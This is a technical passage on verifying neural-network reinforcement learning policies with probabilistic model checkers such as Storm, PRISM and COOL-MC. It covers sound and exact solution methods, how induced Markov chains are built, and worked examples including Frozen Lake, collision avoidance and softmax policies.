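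For each state, *sound value iteration* tracks the probability that the run has reached the target within $k$ steps and the probability that it is still undecided. Together they give a lower and an upper bound. In the slow example they give the answer after one step. The run has succeeded with probability $5\cdot10^{-8}$ and is undecided with probability $1-10^{-7}$, and an undecided run is back where it started. The value therefore satisfies $v=5\cdot10^{-8}+(1-10^{-7})v$, so $v=0.5$. In larger chains, undecided runs can be in many different states, so the method gives bounds instead of a single number.

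*Optimistic value iteration* assumes that ordinary value iteration has probably come close, then tries to prove it:

1. Run value iteration until the usual test stops it.
2. Guess an upper bound for every state by raising its value slightly.
3. Apply one more round to the guesses. If no guess rises, they are all true upper bounds.
4. If the guesses turn out to be too low, return to step 1 with a stricter threshold.

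Hartmanns and Kaminski demonstrate this on a small MDP whose true value is 0.5, with a threshold of 0.05. Value iteration stops at 0.42, an error of 0.08. The guess is 0.47, but another round raises it to 0.476, so the method rejects it and continues with a threshold of 0.008. The value climbs to 0.474 and the next guess is 0.524. This time the extra round lowers the guess to 0.519, while the lower value rises to 0.479. The true value must lie between these two numbers, and the method returns the midpoint, 0.499.

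The proof in step 3 adds little time on most models. In tests on 94 benchmark problems, optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration, and the larger overheads were often on problems where plain value iteration gave a wrong answer. The method is not guaranteed to finish, although it did on every benchmark. In the slow example, it would need roughly as many rounds as interval iteration.

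Storm offers all three methods, and PRISM's manual lists interval iteration for both chains and MDPs. In both tools, the user has to select these methods explicitly.

### Calculating with fractions

The remaining rounding errors disappear if the tool stores every number as a fraction. Value iteration is a poor fit for this because the numerators and denominators keep growing. On Frozen Lake, each round can multiply the denominators by 3, so after 1,000 rounds they could have almost 500 digits, although the answer is 14/17.

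Storm therefore uses two other methods. One is Gaussian elimination with fractions. On a full model, Storm combines it with *policy iteration*, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. The other is *rational search*, which finds simple fractions close to an approximate solution and checks whether they satisfy the equations. On Frozen Lake, for example, it could turn 0.8235294 into 14/17 and confirm the result by substitution. If the check fails, Storm computes a better approximation and tries again.

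PRISM's exact mode is a special case of its method for models with unknown parameters, so it is limited to relatively small models. For Markov chains, the supported queries listed in the manual include "until" without a step bound and expected rewards up to a target, but not step-bounded queries such as `F<=100`.

Hensel and colleagues compared Storm's modes on 96 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory for each. They counted a result as wrong if it differed from the reference value by more than 0.1%.

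| Storm's mode | Solved | Wrong | Out of time or memory | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| Sound methods | 73 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| Fractions | 43 | 0 | 39 | 14 |

The sound methods took little extra time, but the comparison favours them somewhat because they only had to reach a relative precision of $10^{-3}$, while the default mode used its usual $10^{-6}$. Rounding probably caused their two wrong results, since Storm's sound methods still calculate with rounded numbers. The benchmarks also include MDPs and continuous-time models, so the failure rates do not apply directly to induced chains.

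For a chain of a few thousand states, it seems sensible to try computing with fractions first and use a sound method if that takes too long. Another option is to leave a margin for numerical error, as Gross does by allowing $10^{-4}$ for Storm's error when judging networks.

### Proving the software correct

A sound method helps only if the program implements it correctly. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler, 2025) lists bugs, faulty outside libraries, unsound algorithms and rounding as sources of wrong results. Published algorithms can contain mistakes too. The original pseudocode for sound value iteration left out a detail, and the omission causes trouble on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

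In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof down to the axioms. They first proved that interval iteration is correct for real numbers, then derived low-level code from the proven algorithm. The code always rounds the lower values down and the upper values up, so rounding can widen the interval but can't push the true value out of it.

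Kohlen and colleagues built the verified code into the model checker mcsta and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states. It was about as fast as the unverified versions, and the bounds came within $10^{-6}$ of each other every time. The proof for the final code guarantees that the bounds are valid, but not that they will converge. It also assumes that the rest of mcsta, such as the part that reads the model, produces a correct MDP.

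The alternative is to leave the solver unverified and check each answer. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues extended Storm to output each result with a *certificate* that a small, formally verified program can check. They used this to certify the reference results of the benchmark set for the first time.

A certificate for an upper bound is a list of values, one per state. It is valid if no value rises in another round of value iteration, which is the same test that optimistic value iteration uses. The Frozen Lake grid of seventeenths passes because another round leaves every number unchanged. The reverse test, that no value falls, does not work for lower bounds because it would accept a value of 1 for every state, the false solution that the graph search rules out on Frozen Lake. Certificates for lower bounds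 therefore include extra information, such as a second number for each state that works like a distance to the target.

As Schäffeler notes, a certificate checker is easier to verify than a whole solver, and an independent party can run it. A verified solver avoids the work of producing certificates. Neither approach covers the step specific to neural policies, in which a tool queries the network and builds the chain. If that step records the wrong action, the certificate will be valid for the wrong chain.

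### Rounding inside the network

The network's outputs are also rounded numbers. A deterministic policy picks the action with the largest output, so a small rounding error can change the action if two outputs are almost equal. Schäffeler points out that the result of a floating-point calculation can depend on the order of operations. Different processors or software libraries may add a network's products in different orders, so the same network could choose one action during verification and another on the robot. This is an inference from how the arithmetic works, not a reported failure of a verified policy.

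Such a flip can have a large effect, because the probability depends on which action is chosen and not on how close the scores were. On Frozen Lake, choosing up instead of left in cell 0 lowers the chance of success from 0.82 to 0. Rounding is unlikely to cause that change in a well-trained network, which would score the two actions at about 0.54 and 0.52. A poorly trained network might score them much closer together.

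One precaution would be to record the margin between the two best actions in every reachable state. Where the margin is very small, the tool could keep both actions and explore the states that either can lead to. This produces a small MDP whose minimum and maximum probabilities bound the true value however the near-ties are resolved. Another precaution is to store the verified actions in a table and run the system from that table.

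A stochastic policy has no such sudden jumps at a near-tie, but its action probabilities must add up to 1. In single precision, the format many networks use, their sum may come out as 0.99999994. On Frozen Lake, the missing $6\cdot10^{-8}$ would change the result by a few millionths at most, but in the slow example, losing that much in every step would lower the computed value from 0.5 to about 0.31. The tool should divide each probability by the sum before building the chain. Dividing with fractions makes the new probabilities add up to exactly 1, while rounded division can still leave an error, though a much smaller one.

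## Collision avoidance: building the chain with COOL-MC and Storm

The Frozen Lake chain has 14 states, few enough to build on paper. In 2022, Gross and colleagues also tested COOL-MC on a task whose chains have millions of states. An agent shares a square grid with two moving obstacles, and the run ends when the agent collides with one of them. At each step the agent tries to move north, east, south or west, and a slickness parameter sets the probability that it stays where it is. A state consists of the coordinates of the agent and both obstacles, plus a flag that marks the end of the run.

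### What happens when COOL-MC checks a network

COOL-MC is a Python program that connects Storm to OpenAI Gym, a widely used interface for reinforcement learning environments. To check a network, the user supplies a PRISM model of the environment, the trained network and a query. Slightly shortened, the command for a collision network in COOL-MC's documentation is:

```
python cool_mc.py --task=rl_model_checking
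  --parent_run_id=<id of the training run>
  --prism_file_path="avoid.prism"
  --constant_definitions="xMax=9,yMax=9,slickness=0.1"
  --prop="T=? [F COLLISION=true]"
```

The command sets the grid size and slickness, which the model file leaves unspecified, so the same file can describe grids of any size. Coordinates start at 0, so `xMax=9` gives ten columns.

Storm then builds the chain state by state, as in the Frozen Lake table. For each new state, it passes the values of the state's variables to a *callback*, a Python function that runs the network and returns the chosen action. Storm evaluates the model's commands for that action and ignores the commands for the other three actions.

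The network can receive only part of the state. Gross and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on bridges, write the chosen action as $\pi(\mathbb{O}(s))$, where $\mathbb{O}$ maps the state to the network's observation. For example, a collision network might receive only the nearer obstacle's position. The chain's states would still contain both obstacles, because both affect what happens next, but the network would choose the same action in any two states with the same observation.

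COOL-MC can also distort the network's observations. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish 8, 9 and 10 units and the true level is 9, the tool queries the network at all three levels and keeps every action it chooses. As with near-ties between two actions, the result is a small MDP whose minimum and maximum probabilities bound the taxi's performance. Alternatively, the tool can give the network a fixed reading, such as 6 for every level from 6 to 10. The policy then remains deterministic, so the result is a chain.

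### Training on a model that is too large to build

Training needs only one state at a time. Storm's *Working with Simulators* describes two kinds of simulator. One steps through a fully built model in memory, which is fast but limits the model's size. The other works directly from the PRISM file, checking which guards are true in the current state and offering the corresponding actions. After the agent chooses one, the simulator draws one of the chosen command's updates at random and computes the next state, without storing the full list of transitions.

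COOL-MC's simulator works in the second way, and a wrapper presents it to the learning algorithm as a Gym environment. A network can therefore train on a grid whose full model would not fit in memory.

Users can also train a network in a separate Gym environment, as Gross and colleagues did for Frozen Lake. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between that environment and the PRISM model, so the user has to make sure they match. If the network's third output means "right" in one and "up" in the other, COOL-MC will build a valid chain, but for a different policy from the one that was trained.

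COOL-MC can also check the network repeatedly during training. By default, it does this every 100 episodes and saves a network only if it improves the value of the query. Building the chain once took 28 seconds on a 5×5 collision grid. At that rate, a training run of 49,700 episodes, the length Gross and colleagues report for their collision network, would include almost four hours of building chains. The documentation recommends training for reward first and adding the query once the reward is acceptable.

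### Writing the callback in Storm's Python library

Anyone can build an induced chain without COOL-MC, because the Python library of Storm has an interface for this purpose, the *action mask*. A mask is a function that receives a state and the number of an action, and returns true if Storm should expand that action. For the delivery robot, the code could look like this:

```python
program = stormpy.parse_prism_program("robot.prism")

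def keep(state, action_index):
    return action_index == network_choice(state)

mask = stormpy.StateValuationFunctionActionMaskDouble(keep)
builder = stormpy.make_sparse_model_builder(
    program, stormpy.BuilderOptions(), mask)
chain = builder.build()
```

The user has to write `network_choice`, which reads the state's variables, runs the network and returns the number of the action it selects. According to Storm's reference page for the mask, the builder calls the mask to check whether to expand an action. On the collision grid, it may therefore call the mask four times in each state. Storing the result of the first call and reusing it for the other three saves time.

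Sometimes a network selects an action whose guard is false in the current state. The mask then rejects every available action, leaving the state with no transitions. The modeller needs a rule for this case, such as taking the best available action, and the deployed system has to follow the same rule. COOL-MC's documentation recommends avoiding the problem by making every action available in every state.

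A mask can also let through more than one command. The PRISM manual notes that action names within a state need not be unique. If two commands named `north` have overlapping guards, a mask that accepts `north` will let both through, and a choice between them remains.

Volk and colleagues define a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state, so a simple check is to compare the number of choices in the finished model with the number of states. If they are equal, the policy has resolved all nondeterminism, and minimum and maximum queries must return the same value.

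### Writing the network's choices into a file

A user can also record all of the network's choices first and give them to the model checker as part of the model. For a small model, the PRISM language is enough. When commands in different modules have the same action name, they happen together, and only if all of their guards are true. An extra module can therefore block every action that the network would not take. For the Frozen Lake policy, it could be:

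```
module network
  [left]  s=0 | s=4 | s=5 | s=6 | s=10 | s>=15 -> true;
  [up]    s=1 | s=2 | s=3 | s=8                -> true;
  [down]  s=9 | s=14                           -> true;
  [right] s=13                                 -> true;
endmodule
```

The update `true` changes no variables. In cell 5, the goal and state 16, all four actions have the same effect, so the table lists all three under `left`. The environment's own commands stay the same, including any probabilities written as 1/3, so this version also works with fractions.

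The PRISM FAQ uses an extra module in a similar way to find the probability that an action ever occurs. The module has a variable that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the action happens, and the query computes the probability that the variable ever becomes 1. This would give, for example, the probability that a trained network ever chooses a particular emergency action.

A module like this becomes unwieldy for a million states. The alternative is to list the chain's transitions in a text file, in the format that PRISM's *Explicit Model Files* defines. The robot's chain under a0 looks like this:

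```
4 6
0 1 0.7
0 2 0.3
1 2 0.8
1 3 0.2
2 2 1
3 3 1
```

The first line gives the number of states and the number of transitions. Each line after that contains a state, a next state and the probability of moving from one to the other. A second file assigns the labels:

```
0="init" 1="deadlock" 2="goal" 3="empty"
0: 0
2: 2
3: 3
```

In the labels file, the first line numbers the labels, and the other lines list each state's labels. The command `prism -importmodel robot.tra,lab -ex` loads both files. The queries use the labels, and PRISM also uses the labels file to determine where runs start. Without it, PRISM starts them in state 0, which happens to be right for the robot.

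The final `-ex` selects PRISM's explicit engine. According to PRISM's *Explicit Model Import*, the symbolic engines that PRISM often uses by default are typically less efficient on imported models, because they rely on regularities that a list of transitions does not show. Storm's documentation describes a similar text format, but users have to adapt PRISM's exported files by hand before Storm can read them.

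The text format stores probabilities as decimals, so it can't represent 1/3 exactly. The user also has to compute the transitions, which a simulator doesn't provide because it returns one random next state instead of the whole distribution. An alternative is the Python library Stormvogel, which Volk and colleagues use in their tutorial. Its users describe an environment with two functions, one that lists the available actions in a state and one that returns the next states with their probabilities. If the first function returned only the network's choice, the library would explore only the induced chain.

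Tabulating the choices can be much faster than using a callback, because neural network software can process thousands of inputs at once, while a callback has to return the choice for one state before Storm moves on to the next.

### A million states on a laptop

Gross and colleagues ran their 2022 experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They report these sizes and times:

| Environment | States, full model | States, chain | Transitions, full model | Transitions, chain | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
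|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock Market | 14,760 | 130 | 89,506 | 377 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Smart Grid | 271 | 40 | 10,144 | 176 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 499,712 | 32,772 | 175 | 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.3 |
| Collision 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
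| Collision 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 211,956,692 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| Collision 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359,797,152 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

In Smart Grid, the network balances energy production against consumption. Crazy Climber and James Bond are simplified Atari games whose states are small images.

Storm ran out of memory on the full model of the 10×10 collision grid, but it could check the chain. On the 12×12 grid, COOL-MC still built the chain, but the check failed.

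The chain for the 10×10 grid has exactly 1,000,000 (100³) states, one for every combination of cells that the agent and the two obstacles can occupy. The other two chains likewise have 121³ and 144³ states. The policy therefore removed hardly any states. The full model has only 77,628 more, which are probably positions stored a second time with the end-of-run flag set, although Gross and colleagues do not explain the difference.

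The saving came from the transitions, which fall to about a quarter because the chain keeps only one of the full model's four actions in each state. In James Bond, which has three actions, they fall to about a third. A state in collision avoidance has 29 next states on average. This would fit two obstacles that each move randomly in one of four directions and an agent that either moves or slips, which gives at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 outcomes, with fewer at the edges.

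### When a policy shrinks the reachable set

The Taxi policy reduces 8,576 states to 252, and the Stock Market policy reduces 14,760 to 130. In the taxi model, the state consists of the taxi's position, its fuel, the passenger's location and destination, and the number of finished jobs. Almost all of this depends on the taxi's actions. The full model includes every detour at every fuel level, but a trained taxi takes a particular route for each job. The main source of chance is where the next passenger appears, and the chain has only about two transitions per state. Similarly, in the stock market model, the agent's trades determine how much capital and stock it holds.

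On the collision grid, four of the six coordinates belong to obstacles that the agent does not control. The obstacles can reach all 100 × 100 combinations of cells under any policy. The policy can restrict only the agent's own position, and even that is hard when the agent slips and has to keep dodging.

A small chain does not indicate a good policy. In another example from COOL-MC's documentation, a network trained for only two episodes produced a chain of just 100,000 states on the same 10×10 grid with the same slickness. This network probably always chose the same direction, so the agent moved along a single row or column. Its ten cells, combined with the 10,000 positions of the obstacles, give exactly 100,000 states. Building the chain took 96 seconds instead of 3,106, but the expected time to a collision was 291 steps, compared with 471 for the network with the larger chain.

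The chain's size does not depend on how probable its reachable states are, either. A state the agent enters once in a billion runs takes up as much memory as one it enters in every run. A policy that almost always keeps the agent in one corner can still induce a chain that includes every position on the grid.

### What limited the size

In 2022, building the chain was the bottleneck. It took about 2.2 milliseconds per state for the 11×11 and 12×12 grids and about 3.1 for the 10×10 grid. James Bond took 12.5 milliseconds per state, perhaps because each of its states consists of 19 values instead of a few coordinates. According to COOL-MC's documentation, building takes a long time because the chain is constructed step by step.

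Memory limited the grid size. If each transition takes 16 bytes, the 12×12 chain needs 1.4 GB for its transitions alone, and the solver needs working space as well. The number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's side, so ten times as much memory would extend the limit only from 11×11 to about 16×16. A third obstacle on the 10×10 grid would multiply the number of states by 100.

These figures come from an old laptop, so they don't show the method's current limits. The largest MDPs that Kohlen and colleagues solved with their verified code had 100 million states, over 30 times as many as the chain that failed in 2022. However, building a chain of that size through a callback would take two and a half days at 2.2 milliseconds per state. Gross and colleagues' 2026 paper on platelet inventories describes how later versions of COOL-MC still query the policy in each reachable state,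 so a slow policy remains a problem even with plenty of memory.

### 470.73 steps to a collision

For the 10×10 grid, Gross and colleagues computed the expected time until the first collision with the query `T=? [F COLLISION=true]` and got 470.73. Storm's *Properties* explains that time in a discrete model means steps, so this is an average number of moves. Assigning a reward of 1 per step and using the query `R=? [F COLLISION=true]` would give the same number.

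Let $t_s$ be the expected number of steps to a collision from state $s$. It is 0 if a collision has already happened. From any other state, the agent makes one move and then continues from wherever it ends up:

$$t_s = 1+\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s,s')\,t_{s'}$$

The equations for probabilities look the same but without the 1. For a general reward, $rew(s)$ replaces the 1.

A toy chain with three states shows how this works. While the obstacles are *far* from the agent, one comes near with probability 0.1 in each step. While an obstacle is *near*, it hits the agent with probability 0.05, moves away with probability 0.45 and stays near with probability 0.5. The equations are

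$$t_{far}=1+0.9\,t_{far}+0.1\,t_{near},\qquad t_{near}=1+0.5\,t_{near}+0.45\,t_{far}.$$

The first simplifies to $t_{far}=10+t_{near}$. Substituting this into the second gives $t_{near}=110$, so $t_{far}=120$. With a reward of 1 for each step in *near* and 0 otherwise, the same method shows that an obstacle is near for 20 of these 120 steps on average.

Most runs may end before the average of 470.73 steps. If the risk of a collision were the same in every step, it would be 1/470.73, or about 0.21%. Half of all runs would then end within 326 steps, and 19% within the first 100. These figures are rough because the real risk depends on where the obstacles are. The query `P=? [F<=100 COLLISION=true]` would return the correct probability of a collision within the first 100 steps.

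The decimals may not be reliable either. If Storm had used plain value iteration with its default relative threshold of $10^{-6}$, the iteration would have stopped about 0.2 steps below the true value for a chain with this constant risk.

According to the paper's appendix, the network was trained on a 5×5 grid without slipping. The figure of 470.73 is for a grid with four times as many cells and a slickness of 0.1, neither of which was part of its training. On the 11×11 grid, where the agent has more room, the same network lasts 546.18 steps on average. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) recommends this approach for models too large to analyse in full, with the policy trained on a smaller MDP and then checked on the chain it induces in the original.

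### Why the answer can be infinite

The result of 470.73 also proves that the agent is certain to collide eventually, because the expected time would otherwise be infinite. The toy chain shows why if we add a *shelter*, a place that no obstacle can enter and the agent never leaves. In each step in *far*, the agent finds the shelter with probability 0.01, and the probability of staying in *far* drops to 0.89. The equation for the shelter is $t=1+t$, which has no finite solution. Since *far* can lead to the shelter and *near* can lead to *far*, their expected times are infinite too.

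From *far*, the probability of ever colliding is now exactly 0.5, and many of the runs that collide do so quickly. The infinite result doesn't show this, because it would also be infinite if only one run in a million reached the shelter. PRISM's FAQ therefore suggests first checking whether the probability of reaching the target is 1. On a full model, the maximum expected reward is finite only if every policy reaches the target with probability 1, while the minimum is finite if at least one policy does.

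For rewards other than time, the infinite value is partly a convention. PRISM uses it because a run that never reaches its target usually keeps collecting reward forever, which is true of time but not of every reward. If the toy chain counts only the steps in *near*, a run that ends in the shelter stops collecting reward. The query `R=? [F "collision"]` still returns infinity, whereas `R=? [C]`, which adds up the reward over the whole run, returns 10. `R=? [C<=100]` counts only the first 100 steps, so it is always finite.

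According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, sums of rewards require non-negative numbers, so a model cannot express a penalty as a negative reward. COOL-MC can be set to treat the model's positive numbers as penalties during training. The same PRISM page describes an optional discount factor, as in `R=? [C{discount=0.99}]`, which brings the query closer to the quantity that training maximises.

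Discounted and undiscounted values can rank policies very differently. The collision network was trained with a reward of 100 for each step without a collision and a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that never collides would earn a discounted total of 10,000. One with a constant collision risk of 0.21% per step would earn about 8,300, only 17% less, although its expected time to a collision is 471 steps instead of infinity.

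## Policies that choose actions at random: Freeway, Crazy Climber and quantum circuits

The Frozen Lake and collision networks are deterministic policies, but many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network as a stochastic policy. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, shifts probability in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected.

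Such a network usually ends in a *softmax*, a formula that turns a score $z_a$ for each action into a probability:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every action gets a positive probability, however low its score. This affects the size of the induced chain and the model-checking results.

### Merging the actions

The induced chain combines the policy's random draw of an action with the environment's random draw of the next state:

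$$P^{\pi}(s,s')=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,Tr(s,a,s')$$

Gross and Spieker build this chain in two stages. In their example, an agent at position A can choose UP, DOWN or NOP (do nothing). UP leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. DOWN leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The policy chooses UP with probability 0.3 and DOWN with probability 0.7, and it never chooses NOP.

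The first stage keeps every action that has a positive probability and explores the states these actions lead to. The result is still an MDP, in which A has the two actions UP and DOWN. The second stage merges them, weighting each by its probability:

| Next state | Through UP | Through DOWN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.52 |
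| D | 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.42 |

After the merge, the chain no longer records whether the agent reached C by going up or down. If a query depends on the action, such as whether the agent ever uses an emergency brake, the modeller has to store the last action in the state. A reward that depends on the action is replaced by its average over the actions, with the same weights.

The value of a stochastic policy is generally not an average of the values of deterministic ones, because the agent draws a new action each time it visits a state. On Frozen Lake, going left in cell 0 gave a success probability of 14/17, and going up gave 0. A policy that chooses between the two with a fair coin in cell 0, and otherwise follows the trained network, also reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17 rather than the average of the two values, because an agent that goes up this time can still go left later.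 However, the average number of moves to cell 9 rises from 18 to 54.

### One network, three models

In 2022, COOL-MC simplified stochastic policies by taking only the most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker compared this simplification with the full stochastic chain and with the full model, using three networks they had trained with PPO.

Freeway is a simplified Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road by moving up, moving down or waiting. A run ends when a car hits the chicken or when the chicken reaches the other side, which earns a reward of 1. In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects by moving left, moving right or waiting. Avoidance is the collision grid with two moving obstacles, this time with 5×5 cells.

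| Query | Model | States | Transitions | Result | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | Shortcut | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| | Stochastic chain | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 |
| | Full model | 496 | 2,800 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Freeway: turn back | Shortcut | 21 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| | Stochastic chain | 272 | 1,120 | 1.0 | 6 |
| | Full model | 272 | 1,552 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Crazy Climber: collide | Shortcut | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.0 | 146 |
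| | Stochastic chain | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.0 | 1,313 |
| | Full model | 40,960 | 385,024 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | Shortcut | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| | Stochastic chain | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 |
| | Full model | 15,625 | 1,529,185 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The results for the full model are maxima over all policies. For Freeway, the maximum shows that some policy always gets the chicken across, so the trained network's probability of doing so is 0.3 below the best possible. For the two collision queries, the maximum is the worst case, so it is of little use for judging how safe a policy could be. The minimum would be more useful, and for Crazy Climber it must be 0 because the shortcut policy never collides.

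On Freeway, unlike on Frozen Lake, the network's training score is a fair estimate of its success probability, because PPO collects the score with the same random policy used to build the Markov chain, without extra exploration. The average score over 100 episodes was 0.78, less than two standard errors above the computed probability of 0.7.

On Avoidance, we can infer what the most likely actions do from the size of the shortcut's chain. The two obstacles alone have 25 × 25 = 625 possible positions, so the agent never leaves its first cell. If each obstacle moves in a random direction and stays put when it hits a wall, a count by hand gives 8,698 transitions with the agent in a corner and 8,513 with it anywhere else. The agent therefore starts in a corner and keeps pushing against the wall.

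The stochastic policy can leave the corner, and its chain covers all 25 cells, yet its risk is the same to two decimals. Its training score of 6,194 fits this result. The policy earns 100 points for each step without a collision, so the score corresponds to about 62 steps per episode. A constant risk per step that adds up to 0.84 over 100 steps would give an average of 55 steps.

### Why the climber is certain to collide

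The shortcut fails completely on Crazy Climber. It gives a collision probability of 0, while the stochastic policy's actual probability is 1. The shortcut's chain has exactly a fifth of the full model's states, which would fit a climber that stays in one safe column. The stochastic policy may choose the same action nearly every time, but it occasionally picks another, and eventually one of these puts the climber under a falling object.

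The size of the risk makes no difference if the query has no time limit:

| Risk per step | Within 100 steps | Within 10,000 steps | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

By the argument used for cell 9 on Frozen Lake, it is enough that a collision remains possible from every state the chain can reach, even if some steps carry no risk.

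As on Frozen Lake, a graph search can find answers of exactly 0 or 1 without using the transition probabilities. Changing these probabilities therefore cannot affect such an answer unless it adds or removes a transition. *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (2021) uses this fact for chains with adjustable probabilities.

Softmax policies all give every action a positive probability, so in a given environment they all induce the same graph. If one softmax network collides with probability 1, then so does every other, including an untrained one with random weights. The result for Crazy Climber is correct, but it depends on the game, not on what the network learned. The climber's average training score of 76 levels per episode is more informative, as would be a query with a step limit or one for the expected number of steps to a collision.

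The second Freeway query has the same problem. It computes the probability that the chicken, once on the road, turns back to where it started. Gross and Spieker conclude from the result of 1.0 that it certainly does. If that result is exact, every softmax network gives 1.0 on this road, so the chicken need not have learned to turn back. The probability of reaching the other side does depend on the network, because a run can end in two ways and the action probabilities determine how often each happens.

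### The saving in states disappears

In all four comparisons, the stochastic chain has the same number of states as the full model, because no action has probability zero and so the first stage removes nothing. The second Freeway query has fewer states, 272 instead of 496, because it is decided before the chicken has crossed the whole road.

Only the number of transitions falls, because different actions often lead to the same state. On Avoidance, each of the agent's four actions leads either to a neighbouring cell or, after a slip, back to the current one. On the 5×5 grid, a cell has an average of 7.2 outcomes but only 4.2 different destination cells, or 58% as many. Counting the obstacles' moves as before gives both published totals exactly. On the 10×10 grid, a softmax policy would leave roughly 70 million of the 119 million transitions, compared with 29 million for the deterministic network.

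Building the chain also takes far longer than building the full model (1,313 seconds against 0.4 on Crazy Climber). Running the network probably accounts for little of this time, because on Avoidance the stochastic chain took 85 milliseconds per state and the shortcut 2.4, although both query the same small network once per state. Most of the time presumably goes into creating and merging the transitions one by one.

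Since the states are the same, it would make sense to skip the first stage. Storm could build the full model in 0.4 seconds, the network could process all 40,960 states in one batch, and a few matrix operations could do the merging. The full model would have to fit in memory, but the stochastic chain already needs more than half that much.

A softmax computed in floating point can give an action a probability of exactly zero. In single precision, this happens when the action's score is more than about 104 below the best one. That action's transition then disappears from the chain, which can change a model-checking result of probability 1.

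### Which policy will run?

The shortcut is exact for an agent that always takes the most likely action. Developers often switch off a policy's randomness after training, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses this step for problems with constraints.

Switching off the randomness can make a policy worse. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) proves this for controllers that add random noise to their actions during training. In some environments, the parameters that work best with noise are not the best without it, and the resulting loss in performance is at least proportional to the size of the noise.

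Making a softmax policy always take its most likely action can completely change the result. On Crazy Climber, it lowers the probability of a collision from 1 to 0. On Frozen Lake, it can make a policy worse. A policy that goes up in cell 0 with probability 51% and left with probability 49%, and otherwise acts like the trained network, reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17. If it always takes its most likely action, it always goes up in cell 0 and never reaches the frisbee. The Markov chain should therefore describe the version that will run. If that is still undecided, checking both versions is a good way to choose.

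### What happens if a tool drops the unlikely actions

The chains would be small again if the tool deleted every action with a probability below, say, one in a million and rescaled the others to add up to 1. But this can completely change the answer to an unbounded query. Suppose the policy in cell 0 goes left with probability $p$ and up otherwise. The Frozen Lake equations then give a success probability of 14/17 for every positive $p$ and 0 for $p=0$. The average number of moves to cell 9 is $36/p-18$, so at $p=10^{-6}$ the agent needs about 36 million moves on average.

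In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study jumps of this kind. The distance between two states of a chain is an upper bound on how much they can differ in, for example, their probability of ever reaching a certain label. In the paper's opening example, two states are 0.05 apart, but an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities makes the distance jump to 1. Their polynomial-time algorithm decides whether the distance between two states can jump like this. In their experiments, it added little to the time needed to compute the distance.

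The error from deleting actions can be bounded using their probability and the length of the run. Suppose that the deleted actions have a total probability of at most $\delta$ in every state. The original and trimmed policies behave alike until the original takes a deleted action, which happens within $n$ steps with probability at most $n\delta$. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, the 100-step query on Avoidance can change by at most 0.0001. For an unbounded query, $n$ becomes the average number of steps until the original policy's run is decided. With about 49 steps, as for the trained Frozen Lake network, the error is at most 0.00005. With 36 million steps, the bound is 36, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

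A safer method is to send the dropped probability to an extra absorbing state. The probability of reaching the target in the smaller chain is a lower bound on the true value, and adding the probability of reaching the extra state gives an upper bound. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) does this for continuous-time models with very large or infinite state spaces. It stops following a path when the path's estimated probability falls below a threshold. For a genetic switch that should flip within 2,100 seconds, a threshold of $10^{-3}$ gave bounds of 0 and 0.9997 on the probability that it does. Lowering the threshold to $10^{-9}$ narrowed the bounds to 0.99174 and 0.99180.

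All the queries in these tests had a time limit. Without one, probability can keep moving into the extra state until none is left in the other states. If the Crazy Climber shortcut had sent the probability it ignored to the extra state instead of discarding it, the bounds would have been 0 and 1. Those bounds are correct, and they would at least have shown that the shortcut's answer of 0 was unreliable.

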